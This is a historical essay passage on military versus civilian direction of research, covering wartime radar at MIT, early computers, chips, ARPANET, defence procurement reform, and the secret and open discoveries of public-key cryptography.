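Loomis's committee wanted a single laboratory for microwave radar and chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to host it. MIT's president, Karl Compton, also headed the division of Bush's committee responsible for radar, so he stayed out of the formal decision. The first contract, in October 1940, was for $455,000. The founders chose the name Radiation Laboratory so that outsiders would think the laboratory did nuclear physics, which then seemed remote from war.

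Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, became director. By mid-December he had about 30 physicists, few of whom knew anything about radar. On 4 January 1941 their first set picked up echoes from the Boston skyline. Their aircraft set flew in March. On one test flight it detected surfaced submarines three miles away, although hunting submarines had not been among the original priorities.

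OSRD paid for the laboratory with money from the president's emergency fund, Congress and the armed services. DuBridge and his division heads met weekly as a steering committee to choose among projects after consulting the services. The Army and the Navy kept permanent offices at the laboratory, and by early 1945 about fifty officers visited every day. They could explain what crews needed and ask for changes, but they could not order the scientists to drop a design.

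DuBridge later wrote that the laboratory tried to anticipate military needs and often had to do strenuous "selling" to the services. Gross and Sampat warn that participants' accounts of the wartime effort may not be fully objective, but the history of the laboratory's gun-aiming radar supports DuBridge's. Army artillery officers visited in May 1941 and showed interest in microwaves. The scientists proposed a radar that would lock onto an aircraft and follow it automatically, demonstrated the idea on a roof that month, and built a version in a truck for further research. In Army trials in February 1942, its typical error was under 0.06 degrees in angle and about twenty yards in range. The Army ordered 1,256 sets that April.

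In other cases, the users were the first to push for a project. In July 1941 a British liaison scientist arrived with instructions to steer the laboratory towards anti-submarine radar, and DuBridge began to wind down the night-fighter project. Early in 1942, American Army aircraft without radar attacked only four German submarines in 8,000 flying hours. DuBridge made the submarine problem his top priority, and ten bombers came to Boston to be fitted with microwave radar sets.

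Some of the resistance to the laboratory's growth came from industry. After Pearl Harbor, DuBridge estimated that he needed 3,000 people, six times his existing staff, to handle engineering, emergency production, installation and training. Several company representatives on Loomis's committee objected that the laboratory was encroaching on their business and was badly suited to engineering. Loomis insisted that scientists follow their equipment into use, and the committee agreed.

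In August 1945 the laboratory had 3,897 employees, including 1,189 scientists and engineers, and its wartime contracts came to about $100 million. Equipment it designed accounted for about $1.35 billion, nearly half of American spending on radar. A group of only 73 people developed its navigation system, Loran, which covered about 30% of the Earth's surface by the end of the war. The laboratory also sent staff to air bases in Britain and Europe to repair and adjust new sets, but commanders still decided where to use the sets.

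### Why radar stayed with civilians

Bush ran both the radar and uranium programmes but asked the Army to take over only uranium, so a general preference for civilian or military control cannot explain the difference. Unlike with fission, the Army also had its own laboratory for radar. Yet in 1940 George Marshall, its chief of staff, told Bush that the approach of war would force military laboratories to concentrate on buying equipment, and that Bush's committee could fill the resulting gaps in research.

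MIT could manage the Radiation Laboratory without the Corps of Engineers because the laboratory needed rooms, workshops and airfields, rather than the enormous plants that uranium work required to make materials nobody had ever produced in quantity. The laboratory spread through MIT's campus, a former milk company building and some hastily built wooden buildings. Its contracts cost roughly a fifth as much as the K-25 uranium plant alone.

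Radar cost more than the bomb, so total cost cannot be the reason. Most of that money went to manufacturing, and companies such as General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Raytheon already made electrical equipment. The Army and the Navy could order radar sets from them through their usual purchasing offices. Production was still difficult, because even an exact copy of a prototype could perform badly. The laboratory helped manufacturers redesign equipment and used a small company to build early sets by hand. Emergency orders for such sets supplied the services with more than $30 million worth of equipment between 1943 and 1945.

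Radar also had many more users. The Navy wanted sets for ships, the Army for guns, and the air forces for bombers and fighters, and Britain had its own requests. If the Army had run the laboratory, it would have controlled research that the Navy depended on. Leslie Groves kept the Navy's uranium work at a distance for nearly two years, which suggests that Army control of radar might have gone badly. A civilian laboratory could work for rival services without any one of them controlling its research.

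Secrecy seems less important. Radar was closely guarded too, and the laboratory's recruits signed secrecy agreements before learning what they would work on. But radar could not stay hidden once thousands of crews were using it. In February 1943 the Germans recovered a magnetron from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam. The Army could keep the bomb project secret until the bomb was first used, which made strict control over sites and staff more valuable.

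I think the need for new plants mattered most, because it was the problem Bush could not solve through contracts with universities. But two programmes are too few to separate its effect from those of the number of users and the existing industry, since all three factors favoured civilian direction of radar.

Because the laboratory's staff were civilians, they could be drafted. In spring 1944 the official in charge of the draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty of the laboratory's men. Karl Compton complained to the War Department that morale had reached "an all-time low", and Bush's office secured their exemption. German Army Ordnance had failed to keep its uranium researchers from being drafted in 1941, so military control did not guarantee better protection.

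### Patents after the war

The laboratory closed in December 1945 and published much of its technical knowledge in 28 volumes between 1947 and 1951. Anyone could learn from them, whereas American law kept information about nuclear weapons secret. Military radar research continued, and in 1951 MIT opened Lincoln Laboratory to work on air defence. Civilian airports also adopted the radar method that wartime scientists had developed for guiding aircraft down.

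Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, measured how OSRD contracts affected later invention. They used the records of all 2,254 contracts and other sources, such as Manhattan Project files, to identify 3,137 patented inventions that the wartime programme had funded. They matched these to American patents by county and technology. A "cluster" in their study is one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT.

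For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD funding, then compared this share with annual patenting from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(patents in year t) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect

The cluster effect accounts for places that always produced more patents, and the year effect removes changes common to all clusters. The remaining coefficient, βₜ, shows whether clusters with a larger OSRD share grew faster. They did not before 1940, but Gross and Sampat report that doubling the share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels.

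These percentages may be somewhat high. The tables present β itself as the effect of doubling the share, but in a logarithmic equation, doubling the share multiplies patents by 2^β, so a β of 0.30 means an increase of about 23% rather than 30%. Correcting for this doesn't change the upward trend.

Middlesex County is the most extreme example of this pattern. OSRD funded 45.5% of the county's communications patents between 1941 and 1948. Annual communications patenting there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to its prewar level, and by 1965 was more than ten times that level.

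Across the country, most of the growth came from patents that did not cite OSRD inventions and from organisations that had not been OSRD contractors. Growth was similar in clusters with high and low levels of later government-funded patenting. New companies formed and others moved in, so Gross and Sampat think that concentrations of skilled people and firms sustained the growth. The whole effect came from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and it was strongest in electronics.

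OSRD wanted researchers who could deliver quickly, so some of their counties might have flourished anyway. The matching trends before 1940 make this less likely but do not rule it out. Clusters also competed for people and companies, so part of Middlesex's gain may have come at other counties' expense. To check for a national effect, Gross and Sampat compared countries. They found that after the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50% more than patenting in Britain and France. But Britain had spent heavily on the war and Germany had occupied France, so other effects of the war may explain part of the difference.

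The study also cannot show whether civilian direction helped, because it compares places that received more OSRD funding with places that received less, regardless of who directed the work. Its data include several hundred patents from the Manhattan Project, where the Army directed most of the work.

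## Computers, microchips and the internet

The US military lost its lead in computing between 1943 and 1994, though it never held every leading role and lost the ones it did hold at different times. In 1943 the Army paid a university to build an electronic computer because no company sold one. By 1994 companies were selling the public newer chips than the ones in weapons, which was part of the reason the Secretary of Defense told the armed services that year to replace their own specifications with commercial standards wherever those were adequate.

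### ENIAC and Colossus

The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory needed firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim for a given range and weather. Each table took thousands of calculations. John Mauchly, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and the engineer J. Presper Eckert proposed to do the arithmetic with vacuum tubes, the glass valves that controlled currents in radios. The Army gave the university a contract in 1943. The machine, ENIAC, started work a few weeks after the war ended. Its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

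The Army paid for ENIAC and chose the problem it was built to solve, and the Army Research Laboratory's *ARL Computing History* describes ENIAC and its successors as "conceived of and built to address pressing Army needs". But Mauchly had wanted a fast calculator for studying the weather before the Army took an interest, and Britain had a large electronic machine running before ENIAC.

That machine was Colossus, which Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, built for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. They used it from early 1944 to help read the German high command's teleprinter messages. Some of the codebreakers had doubted that a machine with well over a thousand valves would run reliably. Colossus was not a general-purpose computer, but it was electronic and was working nearly two years before ENIAC. The British government kept it secret until the 1970s, so for three decades histories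 of computing began with the American machine, and no British company could sell anything based openly on Colossus.

American designs spread much further. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had advised the ENIAC team, built a computer in Princeton with money from the Navy and other agencies, and government laboratories and companies copied its design. Eckert and Mauchly left the university to start a company, which Remington Rand bought in 1950. Their Univacs were the first American computers on the market, and the government bought the first three, for the Census Bureau and an Air Force command.

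### SAGE and the rise of IBM

Military funders did not always get what they ordered. In 1944 the Navy asked MIT for a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Jay Forrester, who led the computer work, decided by early 1946 to build a fast general-purpose digital computer instead, called Whirlwind. He had planned to spend $875,000 over two years, but by 1947 his estimate was almost $3 million. By 1949 Whirlwind took nearly 65% of the mathematics research budget of the Office of Naval Research. The Navy had let Forrester choose the goal, but it still controlled the funding, and for 1951 it planned to cut Whirlwind from $1.15 million a year to $250,000.

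The Air Force rescued the project. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defence, saw that Whirlwind could process radar reports fast enough to track bombers as they approached. This led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Each of its 23 centres had two computers, one running and one on standby, which took in data from more than a hundred sources and showed aircraft on screens.

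MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed the system and ran itself much as the wartime Radiation Laboratory had. Norman Taylor, one of the designers, recalled using a fund for advanced research to build a large memory without asking the steering committee: "We didn't tell anybody what it was for; we didn't have to." The Air Force set the mission and funded the work, while civilian engineers made most of the technical choices.

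SAGE cost $8–12 billion and was already out of date as a defence when the Air Force finished it in 1963, because missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat. Its effect on industry lasted longer. Forrester's magnetic-core memory, which stored each bit in a tiny ring of ferrite, was the standard computer memory until the early 1970s. IBM built 56 computers for SAGE, earned more than $500 million from them, and had 7,000 to 8,000 employees on the work at its peak. IBM drew on that experience for SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964. The company that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people in computer systems by 1963, and 6,000 of them had already left for other employers.

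In the 1950s federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development, and in 1963 they still paid for about 35%. According to the National Research Council, the commercial computer industry became able to survive without government money in the early 1960s, less than twenty years after ENIAC.

### A telephone company's transistor

Vacuum tubes were bulky and fragile. A 1952 study found that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of them. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented the vacuum tube's replacement, the transistor, in 1947 at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. A transistor uses a small piece of a semiconductor, such as germanium or silicon, to switch or amplify a current.

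Bell developed the transistor because it wanted better switches for telephone exchanges. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper on the microelectronics industry, reports that several historians found no evidence that military demand did much to bring about the invention. The funding was private, but the National Research Council notes that people often count AT&T's research as quasi-public because the company was a regulated monopoly that could recover research costs from its customers.

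Bell Labs showed the transistor to the armed services before announcing it in the summer of 1948. The services could have pressed for secrecy, as they had with radar, but they let Bell publish. They moved at once to give Bell a development contract, about half a year after the invention, and during the 1950s the Defense Department paid for roughly a quarter of Bell's transistor research without taking it over.

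Because the transistor was not classified, Bell could license it to other manufacturers. One of them, Texas Instruments, sold the first silicon transistor in 1954 and had no competitor for three years. Silicon was harder to purify than germanium but worked over a wider range of temperatures, which the military needed. In the middle and late 1950s, the services paid about twice as much per device as private customers did. By paying more, they could influence what companies made without owning the laboratory.

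### The integrated circuit and its first buyers

A circuit of separate transistors still needed many soldered connections, which often failed. In 1952 Geoffrey Dummer, who worked at a British government radar laboratory, suggested making a whole circuit in one solid block. The American armed services agreed that circuits had to shrink, and each backed its own method. The Army spent $26 million on stackable modules, mostly at RCA. The Navy tried thin films, and the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics", devices whose parts would not correspond to ordinary components.

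None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a handmade one, built on a single bar of germanium without government funding, on 12 September 1958. The following July, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent on a version that a factory could mass-produce, because it used Fairchild's method for making flat transistors in the surface of a silicon wafer. A 1977 MIT study that Slomovic quotes concluded that almost none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects.

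Military demand still influenced the invention. Texas Instruments apparently had only military customers in mind when Kilby did his work, and the Air Force soon gave the company $1.15 million to develop silicon circuits. Private buyers were sceptical. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided against using integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers.

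Two government decisions created the market for integrated circuits. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use them in the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them to guide the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The next table uses sales figures that Slomovic reprints. Private purchases are total sales minus government purchases. The economist John Tilton estimated the government shares for 1962 to 1964.

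| Year | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) | Private purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

Government purchases rose every year, but their share fell because private purchases grew from nothing to $197 million in six years. The government column also includes NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the Federal Aviation Agency, so the military share was smaller than these percentages. NASA's Apollo programme was civilian, although it was funded because of the Cold War.

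### How guaranteed orders cut prices

A factory makes hundreds of chips on one wafer of silicon, and processing the wafer costs about the same however many of them work. Suppose a wafer holds 200 chips and costs $1,000 to process. If 20 chips work, each working chip costs $50. If engineers find the causes of failure and 100 chips work, the cost falls to $10. They find those causes mainly by making more wafers, so the cost of a chip falls as the factory's total output grows. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost by a quarter, ten doublings bring it down to about 6% of the original.

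Early chips were too expensive for most customers, and without customers a factory could not learn to make cheaper ones. Between 1962 and 1964 the federal government bought about 89% of all integrated circuits by value, so it paid for most of the early learning. It accepted the high prices because missile designers needed to save weight and avoid failures. The government also made payments before delivery, and its engineers told suppliers how the chips had failed in use. The armed services often required a second company to make the same chip, which spread the know-how to competitors.

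Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) printed a projection in which the average chip price fell from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970. Government orders explain only part of the fall in chip prices, since companies also learned to put more components on each chip. The online History of Computer Communications calls government support essential to the market's take-off, and it was essential to the timing. But computer makers also stood to gain from smaller, more reliable circuits, and would probably have bought them a few years later if someone else had brought the price down.

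Broader evidence suggests that military orders encourage invention. *Both Guns and Butter* (Atkinson, 2014) summarises a study by the economist Mirko Draca of American companies between 1966 and 2003. A 10% rise in a firm's military sales was associated with a 0.7% rise in both its own research spending and its patents, twice the effect of a similar rise in civilian sales. The effect is small, and an average over four decades cannot show what happens when the government is almost the only customer.

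### ARPA's network

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to prevent further surprises. ARPA reported to the Secretary of Defense and was independent of the military services. In 1962 it opened a computing office under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers interactively. The office paid for university research, including much of the early work on artificial intelligence.

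By the mid-1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was paying for expensive computers at many universities, but researchers at one site could not use the machines at another. In 1965 Lawrence Roberts connected a computer in Massachusetts to one in California by telephone. The machines worked together well, but the telephone line did not suit them. A call keeps a circuit open the whole time, whereas computers send data in bursts with long gaps between them.

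Packet switching cuts messages into small addressed blocks that share the same lines, and the receiving computer puts them back in order. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues say in *A Brief History of the Internet* (1999) that groups at MIT, the RAND Corporation and Britain's National Physical Laboratory worked on the idea in the 1960s without knowing of one another. Roberts joined ARPA in 1966 and published his plan for the ARPANET the next year. Bolt Beranek and Newman, a private company, won the contract for the switching computers and installed the first at the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969. By the end of the year the network had four sites, all research institutions.

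The popular story is that ARPA built this network to survive a nuclear war. American Heritage, for example, describes its origins alongside the Pentagon's efforts to protect command posts by putting them underground. The story has a real basis in a design for a military communication system that Paul Baran of RAND published in 1964. The system would have so many connected stations that an enemy would have to destroy all of them to silence it, as The Conversation's *How the internet was born* explains. Packets suited Baran's purpose because they could take another route when a station was lost.

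But Baran's system and the ARPANET were separate projects. Leiner and his co-authors call the story a "false rumor" in a footnote to the Internet Society's *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997), though most of them helped build the network and might prefer a peaceful origin. *The ARPA Network* (Roberts and Wessler, 1971) is better evidence. It described the network at the time as a way to share computing resources, even though Roberts then worked for a Pentagon agency and could easily have claimed a military purpose. *ARPANET, Part 1* (2019), a history of the project's beginnings, says the network had "no real military justification".

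ARPA's computing office existed partly because President Kennedy wanted better systems for commanding the armed forces. Jack Ruina, the ARPA director who set up the office, expected basic research to help with this eventually. This military purpose justified the office, but its managers built the ARPANET to share computing resources.

Military needs influenced the internet more than they had influenced the ARPANET. Robert Kahn joined ARPA in 1972 and wanted to connect the ARPANET to networks that used radio and satellites. A radio network had to keep working through jamming and loss of signal, so he needed rules for exchanging data that could cope with lost packets. He and Vint Cerf, then at Stanford, worked out what became TCP/IP, the rules the internet still uses. According to the Internet Society, this work did emphasise surviving the loss of large parts of the network.

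ARPA let its researchers publish, which helped other universities and companies adopt the same network protocols. The Defense Department made TCP/IP a standard in 1980. In 1983 it moved its operational users to a separate network, MILNET, and left the ARPANET to researchers. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, later paid for a network that connected more universities.

### Commercial chips pull ahead

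The federal government bought 48% of American semiconductors in 1960 and 6% in 1973. Its spending fell by about a fifth while the market grew more than sixfold, and manufacturers lost interest in a difficult customer. Military chips had to withstand extreme temperatures and radiation and pass special reliability tests. Suppliers also had to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service, even after commercial customers had moved on to newer ones. Military orders were also less predictable than commercial ones.

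In 1979 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme to regain access to the most advanced chips. It planned to spend about $200 million, but by 1988 the cost was approaching $1 billion. Officials preferred contractors that built military systems, because these would be more likely to use the results. The first phase aimed for chips five times as good as the best then in laboratories, and the contractors delivered working ones.

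Very few VHSIC chips reached weapons. By 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was getting new circuit cards with them. Contractors blamed weapons managers for avoiding an unproven and expensive technology. The Air Force had done the opposite with Minuteman. The Pentagon also restricted commercial use of the chips and the methods for making them, because it feared the Soviet Union would copy them. This angered contractors who had invested about $300 million of their own money and wanted to sell to the larger civilian market.

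Intel had refused from the start to take part in VHSIC. It was about to introduce the 80486, a commercial processor with more than a million transistors, when Slomovic was writing in 1988. General Electric, which the Pentagon had dropped after the first studies, was running its own programme about a year behind VHSIC's schedule. So the Pentagon had probably brought this generation of chips forward by only a short time. It could still direct a programme, but its share of the market was too small to make the industry follow.

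### Perry's order to buy commercial

William Perry, Clinton's second Secretary of Defense, thought the Pentagon could no longer afford an industry of its own. In the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*, he says that chips costing a few dollars in their commercial version cost $10 or $20 in the military one. The Pentagon had 31,000 specifications and standards for making and testing military goods, according to the Clinton White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*, and an Army cookie recipe was more than a dozen pages long.

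Defense Department buyers used to need an exemption to depart from a military specification. On 29 June 1994 Perry signed a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), that required them instead to state what a product should do and let the supplier decide how to make it. If that was impracticable, they had to use a civilian standard. They could use a military specification only "as a last resort", with a waiver. Naval nuclear reactors kept their own rules.

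The Pentagon had already spent more than twenty years trying to reduce its reliance on such specifications, with modest success, according to *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Perry expected to save $700 million a year on electronics alone, but industry executives warned that many other layers of regulation would remain. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) still described the Pentagon's savings as expected, and put them at close to $1 billion a year. Perry wrote that the trouble began earlier, when officials decided what a weapon must be able to do. If they asked for a chip that worked in conditions no civilian would meet, no commercial product would satisfy them.

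### The Technology Reinvestment Project

Buying finished products gives the military no say in what companies develop next. In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to gain some influence, without repeating VHSIC, through a grant scheme called the Technology Reinvestment Project. Jay Stowsky, who reviewed the project in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that VHSIC had led manufacturers to build separate production lines for military chips, which moved military and commercial technology further apart. The new project's managers were supposed to accept the direction private investment had already taken and speed up that work.

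They therefore looked for products that would meet both military and commercial needs. One grant supported a generator for hybrid engines, which would make tanks harder to detect by their heat and make city buses cleaner. Another paid for adapting commercial surgical simulators so that military surgeons could practise treating shrapnel wounds. Defence firms had to apply in teams with commercial companies, universities or national laboratories, and to show that the technology could survive without federal money within five years. The managers often funded two or three competing approaches so that they could drop the weaker ones.

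Stowsky thinks the selection worked well but politics undid the project. The White House had sold it as help for defence workers after the Cold War, and Clinton called it "Operation Restore Jobs". As a research programme, it could not replace jobs quickly, so labour and peace groups lost interest. Defence contractors disliked competing alongside commercial firms for grants that averaged $5.8 million. Because independent reviewers chose the winners, members of Congress could not direct money to their districts, and few had a reason to defend the project.

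It also had to satisfy two kinds of critic. If managers backed research that companies would have done anyway, they seemed to be wasting public money. If they backed research that no company would do, they were likely to end up with features that only the military wanted. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they required service representatives to hold a majority on the selection panels and asked for a report on each new project's military objective. At the start of the 1997 budget year, the Pentagon replaced the scheme with one that served military needs more directly.

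Politics may not be the whole explanation. Many recipients told Stowsky that their grants had only sped up investments they had already planned, so the first kind of critic has a fair point. He was also writing too soon to know whether the products would sell.

### The military's role at each step

| Step | What the military did | Who did the rest |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC and Colossus, 1943–45 | Paid for ENIAC and set the problem; supplied Colossus's task through the codebreakers | University and Post Office engineers designed and built them |
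| Whirlwind and SAGE, 1944–63 | Paid, set SAGE's mission and operated it | MIT designed it and IBM made the computers |
| Transistor, 1947 | Nothing in the discovery; paid for later development | Bell Labs |
| Integrated circuit, 1958–59 | Offered a likely market, but paid for other methods | Texas Instruments and Fairchild |
| Early chip production, 1962–65 | Bought most of the output, together with NASA | Companies developed and made the chips |
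| ARPANET, 1966–83 | Paid through ARPA, whose research managers set the goals | Universities and Bolt Beranek and Newman |
| Chips from the 1970s | Directed VHSIC, but was otherwise a minor customer | Companies that sold mainly to civilians |

The military funded nearly every step but made none of the basic discoveries. It came closest to taking over with SAGE, a huge project whose goal it set, but even then it did not control what IBM built for other customers. It also could not decide how these technologies were used, whereas a president could decide how to use the atomic bomb. By 1968 private buyers were taking almost two thirds of all integrated circuits, and each buyer decided how to use them.

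## Public-key cryptography, found in secret and again in the open

Between 1969 and 1974, mathematicians working for the British government found ways for two people to exchange private messages without first sharing a secret key. The government kept the work secret until 1997. Academics in California and Massachusetts found the same methods in 1976 and 1977 and published them. Companies built their products from the academics' papers, so open research took the lead even though the state had made the discovery first.

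The British mathematicians worked at the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), which intercepts foreign communications and protects British ones. GCHQ is a civilian agency, although the armed forces are among its main customers. Its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), belongs to the Defense Department, and its director is a general or an admiral.

### The problem of sharing a key

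A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret number that the sender and the receiver both need. Until the 1970s, someone had to deliver the key first. Banks sent vetted riders across the country with padlocked briefcases, and the US government shipped keys around the world by the ton, according to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. A courier could sell the keys, and large networks needed many of them. If each pair of people in a network of n needs its own key to talk privately, the network needs (n² − n)/2 keys, or 499,500 for 1,000 people.

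*New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) proposed giving each user two keys, so that businesses could write to strangers over computer networks without waiting for a courier to deliver a key. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it. Singh compares this to handing out open padlocks and keeping the only key. The scheme requires a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse without the private key.

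Diffie and Hellman did not yet have a good system of this kind, but they did have a way for two people to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. It works like this in small numbers:

1. Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number, 19, and a base, 2.
2. Alice secretly picks 5. She works out 2⁵ = 32, divides by 19 and sends Bob the remainder, 13.
3. Bob secretly picks 7. He works out 2⁷ = 128, divides by 19 and sends Alice the remainder, 14.
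4. Alice raises Bob's number to her secret power. 14⁵ is 537,824, which leaves a remainder of 10.
5. Bob does the same with Alice's number. 13⁷ is 62,748,517, which also leaves 10.

Both get 10 because both have in effect calculated 2 to the power 5 × 7. They can now use 10 as the key to an ordinary cipher. The eavesdropper has seen 19, 2, 13 and 14, but to get the key she needs one of the secret powers. With numbers this small, she could find Alice's by trying 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on until she reached 13. With a prime of 200 binary digits, Alice needs at most 400 multiplications to raise a number to her secret power, while the eavesdropper needs about 10³⁰ operations by the best method known in 1976. Mathematicians have since found faster methods, so modern systems use much larger primes. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

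A discovery like this needs no factory or rare material. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets out GCHQ's key step in about a page and cites only one earlier GCHQ report. GCHQ could keep its own papers secret, but it could do little to keep others from the discovery, because anyone with the right mathematics could repeat the work.

### Ellis, Cocks and Williamson

In the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to manage vast quantities of keys. James Ellis, a GCHQ researcher, at first shared the general view that secure communication without a shared secret was impossible. Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which proposed that a person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line, then subtract it to recover the speech. An eavesdropper would hear only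 noise. The receiver needed no key from the caller because he took part in the encryption himself.

Ellis wondered in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he proved that they could in principle. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, his secret report of January 1970, gives a proof that uses three enormous look-up tables. The receiver picks a private number and uses the first table to turn it into a public one. The sender uses the second table to combine the public number with the message. The third table lets the receiver recover the message, but only with the private number. With 100-bit numbers, the second table would have 2²⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so Ellis still needed a formula to replace it.

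*The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) reports that GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle to public-key encryption but could not think of a way to do it. Several studies over the next three years produced nothing useful. Clifford Cocks joined the agency in 1973, after giving up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. About six weeks later his mentor described the problem to him, and he solved it at home that evening. He says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that it helped not to know how many people had already failed.

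In Cocks's method, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends the product, N, to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. Someone who knows the two primes can easily reverse this. Anyone else would have to factorise N, which is very hard when N is large. In *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974), Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, proposed a scheme that passes the message back and forth three times. That autumn he simplified it into the exchange that Alice and Bob used above.

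### Stanford and MIT

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman worked at Stanford University, partly on a National Science Foundation grant. Their first paper, which reached GCHQ in 1976, described the idea but gave no working method. Ellis remarked, "They are where I started in 1969." By November, Diffie and Hellman had published the key exchange. The following April, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described what became known as RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method with a freely chosen exponent.

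| Step | In secret at GCHQ | In the open |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, 1969 | Diffie and Hellman, January 1976 |
| A method based on factorising | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| The key exchange | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

GCHQ led by more than six years on the idea, about three and a half on the factorising method and two on the exchange. The dates in the middle column come from papers GCHQ chose to release, but Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believe them. Diffie also believes them, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

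Diffie and Hellman also had the idea of a digital signature, which GCHQ lacked. If Alice applies her private key to a message, anyone can check the result with her public key, but only she could have produced it. GCHQ had worried about how users would know whom they were dealing with, and Cocks says Ellis found the answer in the Stanford paper.

### Why GCHQ did little with its lead

GCHQ wanted to use the method to save money on distributing keys. Cocks told Chalkdust that the agency seriously considered building it and concluded, correctly at the time, that special hardware would cost too much and still be very slow. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) estimates that one exchange on a minicomputer would take about five minutes, although the timing was largely guesswork. Williamson thought faster equipment was feasible, but by then he had "come to doubt the whole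 theory", because he could not prove that his method was secure. *Some Quotes* records that an academic reviewer of Diffie and Hellman's paper was also "unconvinced".

Cost is a good explanation for why GCHQ did not use public-key cryptography in the 1970s, since the open researchers also had to wait for better computers. The first commercial products appeared around 1985, eight years after RSA. But cost does not explain why GCHQ had no part in what followed. Cocks says that hardly anyone outside government used cryptography professionally in 1973, and he did not foresee the internet. GCHQ's customers were soldiers and diplomats, who already had couriers to deliver keys. Banks and software companies needed the method more, but they could not ask GCHQ for it because they did not know it existed.

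Secrecy also limited how many people could improve the method or find its faults. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published another public-key system, based on a puzzle about adding numbers. Shamir broke it four years later, showing cryptographers that a hard mathematical problem does not guarantee a secure cipher. Ellis kept the secret when he met Diffie in 1982, but told him "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

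GCHQ was about to claim credit in 1987, but the publication of *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's embarrassing memoir, made the government more cautious. The agency released the story in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Matt Blaze, a leading American cryptographer, told colleagues that day that Ellis's history was the most interesting paper he had seen in a while (Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*).

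### The NSA and the researchers

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He warned that researchers who presented such work at international meetings might be exporting weapons technology without a licence, because American law treated ciphers as munitions. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, and a Senate inquiry later accepted that the NSA had not told him to. Stanford's lawyers thought the law did not forbid publication, but they were less sure they could protect students. So at a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' results himself while they stood beside him.

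Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, argued the agency's case in public. The NSA learned a great deal by reading foreign messages, and it would lose that intelligence if American research led other governments to replace weak ciphers. Publication might also expose weaknesses in American systems. The agency could not prove the damage without revealing which messages it could read. Ellis similarly wrote that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it.

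The researchers answered that companies and private citizens needed protection too, and that users could trust a cipher only after outsiders had tried to break it. They also objected to giving up free speech based on evidence they could not see. Foreign mathematicians could make the same discoveries anyway, as those at GCHQ already had.

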